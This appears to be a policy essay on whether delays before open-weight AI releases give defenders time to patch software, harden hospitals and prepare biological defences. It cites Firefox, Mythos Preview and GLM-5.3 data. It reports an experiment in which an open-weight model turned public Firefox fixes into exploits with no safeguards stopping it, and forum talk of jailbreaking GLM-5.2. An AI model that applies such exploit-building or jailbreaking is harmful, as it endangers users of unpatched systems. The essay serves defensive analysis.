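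A year before Toner's essay, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case and described possible protections. It divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions on models affect the first two steps, and adaptation covers the rest. Society can make harmful use harder or riskier, stop an attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage if one succeeds.

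Agreements between countries could make it easier to trace and prosecute people who launch cyberattacks on a power grid. The grid's operators could use AI to find and patch flaws in their software. If an attack succeeded anyway, hospitals with backup generators would keep running, and engineers who had practised restarting the grid would restore power sooner. Generators and drills are especially useful because they don't require anyone to predict which flaw or model the attackers will use.

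Toner still supports limited delays to publication because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it, since defensive work can start earlier. OpenAI had already reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, so she thought the buffer for that danger had begun. She also suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation want a delay of a year or two rather than a permanent ban, which is close to her own position.

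Toner does not promise that the strategy will work. AI might advance so fast that several new dangers arrive within a few years. Someone might also find a technique that makes already published models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without a new release. This is a realistic worry, given how much better GLM-5.2's base model became at hacking when Z.ai trained it further. She does not apply her argument to the risk that AI systems escape human control, because people have far less experience of adapting to that kind of danger.

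Institutions may also fail to use the lag, in which case it mostly postpones the harm. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after its harm was widely understood, and they warn that AI could create problems faster than institutions can respond. Neither work shows that governments would use the lag to protect people.

Another objection is that the frontier is what matters, because defenders with the best model can always protect themselves against attackers with a weaker one. Toner thinks this can work to some extent, but treats it as one part of using the buffer. A better model in a company's data centre doesn't protect a water utility until someone uses it to check the utility's systems.

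### Whether defenders have enough time

Suppose a developer lets trusted defenders use a closed model for a period A before general release, and an open-weight model matches it after a further lag L. The defenders are in time if

A + L > t_find + t_fix + t_install

where the three times on the right are how long they need to find the weaknesses, fix them and install the fixes on the systems that matter.

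Keeping the closed model restricted for longer gives defenders more total time only if they get access sooner than they otherwise would, or if the restriction slows open-weight developers down, for example by preventing them from distilling the model. Otherwise, open-weight developers match the model on the same date, and each extra month of restriction adds a month to A and takes one off L. Restriction also helps by delaying general release, after which attackers may be able to jailbreak the closed model instead of waiting for an open-weight one.

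In April 2026, for example, Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, nearly 20 times its monthly average for 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). A system built around Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, found 271 of them. Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity, meaning that an attacker could exploit them when a user simply visited a malicious page.

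Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, the model built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On this measure, an open-weight model had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview four to five months after Mozilla's April fixes. Mythos Preview never had a general release, so the whole period counts as A + L.

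If finding and fixing the flaws took two months and nearly all users installed the update within another month, the defenders needed three months and had at least four. A hospital that has a device with similar flaws and installs updates once a year would, in the worst case, need 14 months and be exposed for at least nine. Z.ai's two-week delay could help a browser developer but would make almost no difference to that hospital.

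The calculation covers only the flaws that Mozilla found. In October, testers using GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox through a flaw Mozilla had not known about. It may have entered the code after April, or the earlier search may have missed it. Defenders of a large program that changes every week have to keep searching for flaws and meet the timing condition again for each new flaw.

### When a fix reveals the flaw

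Fixing a flaw can also help attackers, because the change to the code shows them where the flaw was. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a fix before users receive it. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported at the end of October 2026 on an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 used published but unshipped fixes to attack six Firefox releases. The model succeeded against all six, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each, and no provider's safeguards stopped the work. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer. The model had up to 48 hours per attack, and its fastest attempt took 12. The six releases were all those current between 17 September and 26 October, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu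 Exploits* (2026).

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research in total, including early tests and building a realistic environment. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about the same spending. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed the flaw that Mozilla had not known about, so the published fixes alone were not enough for these attacks. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect this to make such attacks harder, but make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers overall.

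Even with those limits, the result is a large change from the past. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the fix for the flaw it used, according to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. In a 2020 analysis of 25 known flaws, attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of them. Some attackers are now much faster, with or without AI. Digital Today, citing Google's M-Trends 2026 report, describes attacks that began 20 hours after one flaw was disclosed and less than 10 hours after another was.

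Keeping source code private offers only limited protection. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks from 21 Windows fixes, although Microsoft does not publish Windows source code. Anthropic's researchers concluded that one person could turn a month's fixes into working attacks in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars, The Decoder reports in *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*. Epoch has not tested whether open-weight models can do the same without the source code.

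Firefox and Chrome now both release updates every week. Suppose that fixes become public at random times during the week, that each goes into the next release, and that each reveals enough for an attacker to build an attack. An attacker who needs 48 hours would be ready before the update in five cases out of seven, or 71%. One who needs 12 hours would be ready in 93%. These shares are too high because many fixes would not lead to an attack, but too low because they assume that everyone installs the update the moment it appears.

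A developer can gain more by shortening the time a fix is public before users install it than by fixing flaws slightly faster. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla keeps the details of security bugs private until most users have updated. Mozilla also withholds some of the tests that could show how to trigger a flaw. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla announced a plan in October to stagger fixes to different layers of Firefox's protection. An attacker who needs a flaw in each layer would then be less likely to learn about them at the same time.

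Holding back a fix leaves the flaw open to anyone who has already found it. That risk will increase as more people use capable models to search for flaws. Publishing and shipping a fix on the same day avoids this risk, but leaves little time to test whether the fix breaks something else.

### Hospitals, factories and pathogens

A fix protects only those who have installed it. Most cyberattacks use known flaws that organisations have not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). IT staff often have to test a patch first in case it crashes their systems, and many patches require downtime. A home user only has to restart a browser, but a hospital can't switch off equipment that is keeping a patient alive, and a factory may have to wait for its next planned shutdown.

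Such organisations can protect themselves without patching everything. They can disconnect old machines from the internet, limit what an intruder can reach from one computer, and practise working without their usual systems. These measures don't depend on knowing the flaw, so there is no reason to wait for a new model. Toner suggests a large programme to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, along with plans for recovering from major attacks. Both need money and trained people, which small hospitals and utilities often lack.

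Biological defences take even longer to prepare. Toner's list includes stockpiles of protective equipment, better systems for detecting disease, and screening by companies that make DNA to order, which check whether a requested sequence could come from a dangerous pathogen. A single company could add screening quickly, but attackers can order from one that hasn't, so the protection depends on nearly every supplier in the world taking part.

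Vaccines take longer because people have to test, manufacture and distribute them. Regulators authorised the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast and relied on years of earlier research, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Rough judgements for the different defences, compared with a lag of about four to ten months, look like this:

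| Defence | Slowest step | Likely time | Possible within the lag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser update | getting users to install it | days to weeks | usually |
| Hospital or factory software | testing and planned downtime | months or longer | sometimes |
| DNA screening | getting nearly all suppliers to take part | probably years | only with an early start |
| New vaccine | trials, manufacturing and vaccination | about a year at best | only with an early start |

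The most important defences against biological threats take years to build, so waiting until a closed model shows a dangerous ability would be too late. Governments would have to start before the model exists and choose protection that works against many pathogens, such as masks, clean air or the broad-spectrum antivirals that Toner mentions. The long lead time also strengthens the case for withholding the weights of models with unusual biological abilities, since it makes each extra month before release more valuable.

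### Whether open-weight models favour defenders

Defenders can use open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 attack on its systems. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this claim overstated and thinks attackers adapt faster than institutions do.

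Delangue is right that a good defence spreads easily, since a single fix to Firefox can protect its 200 million users, but Papadatos is also right that many organisations install defences slowly, and a better model for finding flaws does little to speed that up. Hugging Face is also an unusually capable defender, with its own AI engineers and hardware. Analysing an intrusion afterwards is valuable, but it doesn't show that the model would have prevented one.

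Both defenders and attackers appear interested in GLM-5.2. The security company Graphistry said it was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for "frontier-like" cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it. Neither report measures how much anyone achieved with the model.

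Whether publishing a model's weights helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on who already had access to a model as good. Large software companies can apply to use the strongest closed models through programmes such as Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, so an open-weight model that arrives months later adds little for them. It adds more for small companies that can't get into any programme and for those that can't send confidential records to an outside provider. Attackers gain the most where closed models are well protected. Developers could reduce defenders' need for open weights by admitting more defenders to these programmes, but that would not help those whose data has to stay on their own machines.

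Mozilla is more hopeful about the long term. In *The zero-days are numbered*, it explains that security has favoured attackers because they need to find only one weakness, while defenders have too much code to check completely. If AI makes flaws easy to find, defenders can look for all of them. A Mozilla post quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* argues that this "erodes the attacker's long-term advantage", which came from being able to spend months searching for a single flaw.

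But finding most of the flaws is not enough. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, that any one of them is enough for an attack, and that defenders have a 99% chance of finding each. The chance that they miss at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Layers of protection improve the odds. If the flaws are split evenly between two layers and an attacker needs one in each, the chance that both layers still have a flaw falls to about 16%. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that many of the flaws Mythos Preview found in Firefox would have been useful only in combination with others. The 16% figure assumes that defenders miss flaws independently, but a model may overlook a whole type of flaw at once.

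Mozilla's success came from using a closed model before attackers had anything comparable, so it is also not an argument for publishing weights straight away. The longer that head start lasts, the more flaws defenders can remove, but only in software that someone still maintains. Many hospitals and factories rely on equipment whose manufacturers have stopped issuing fixes, where easier ways of finding flaws mostly benefit attackers.
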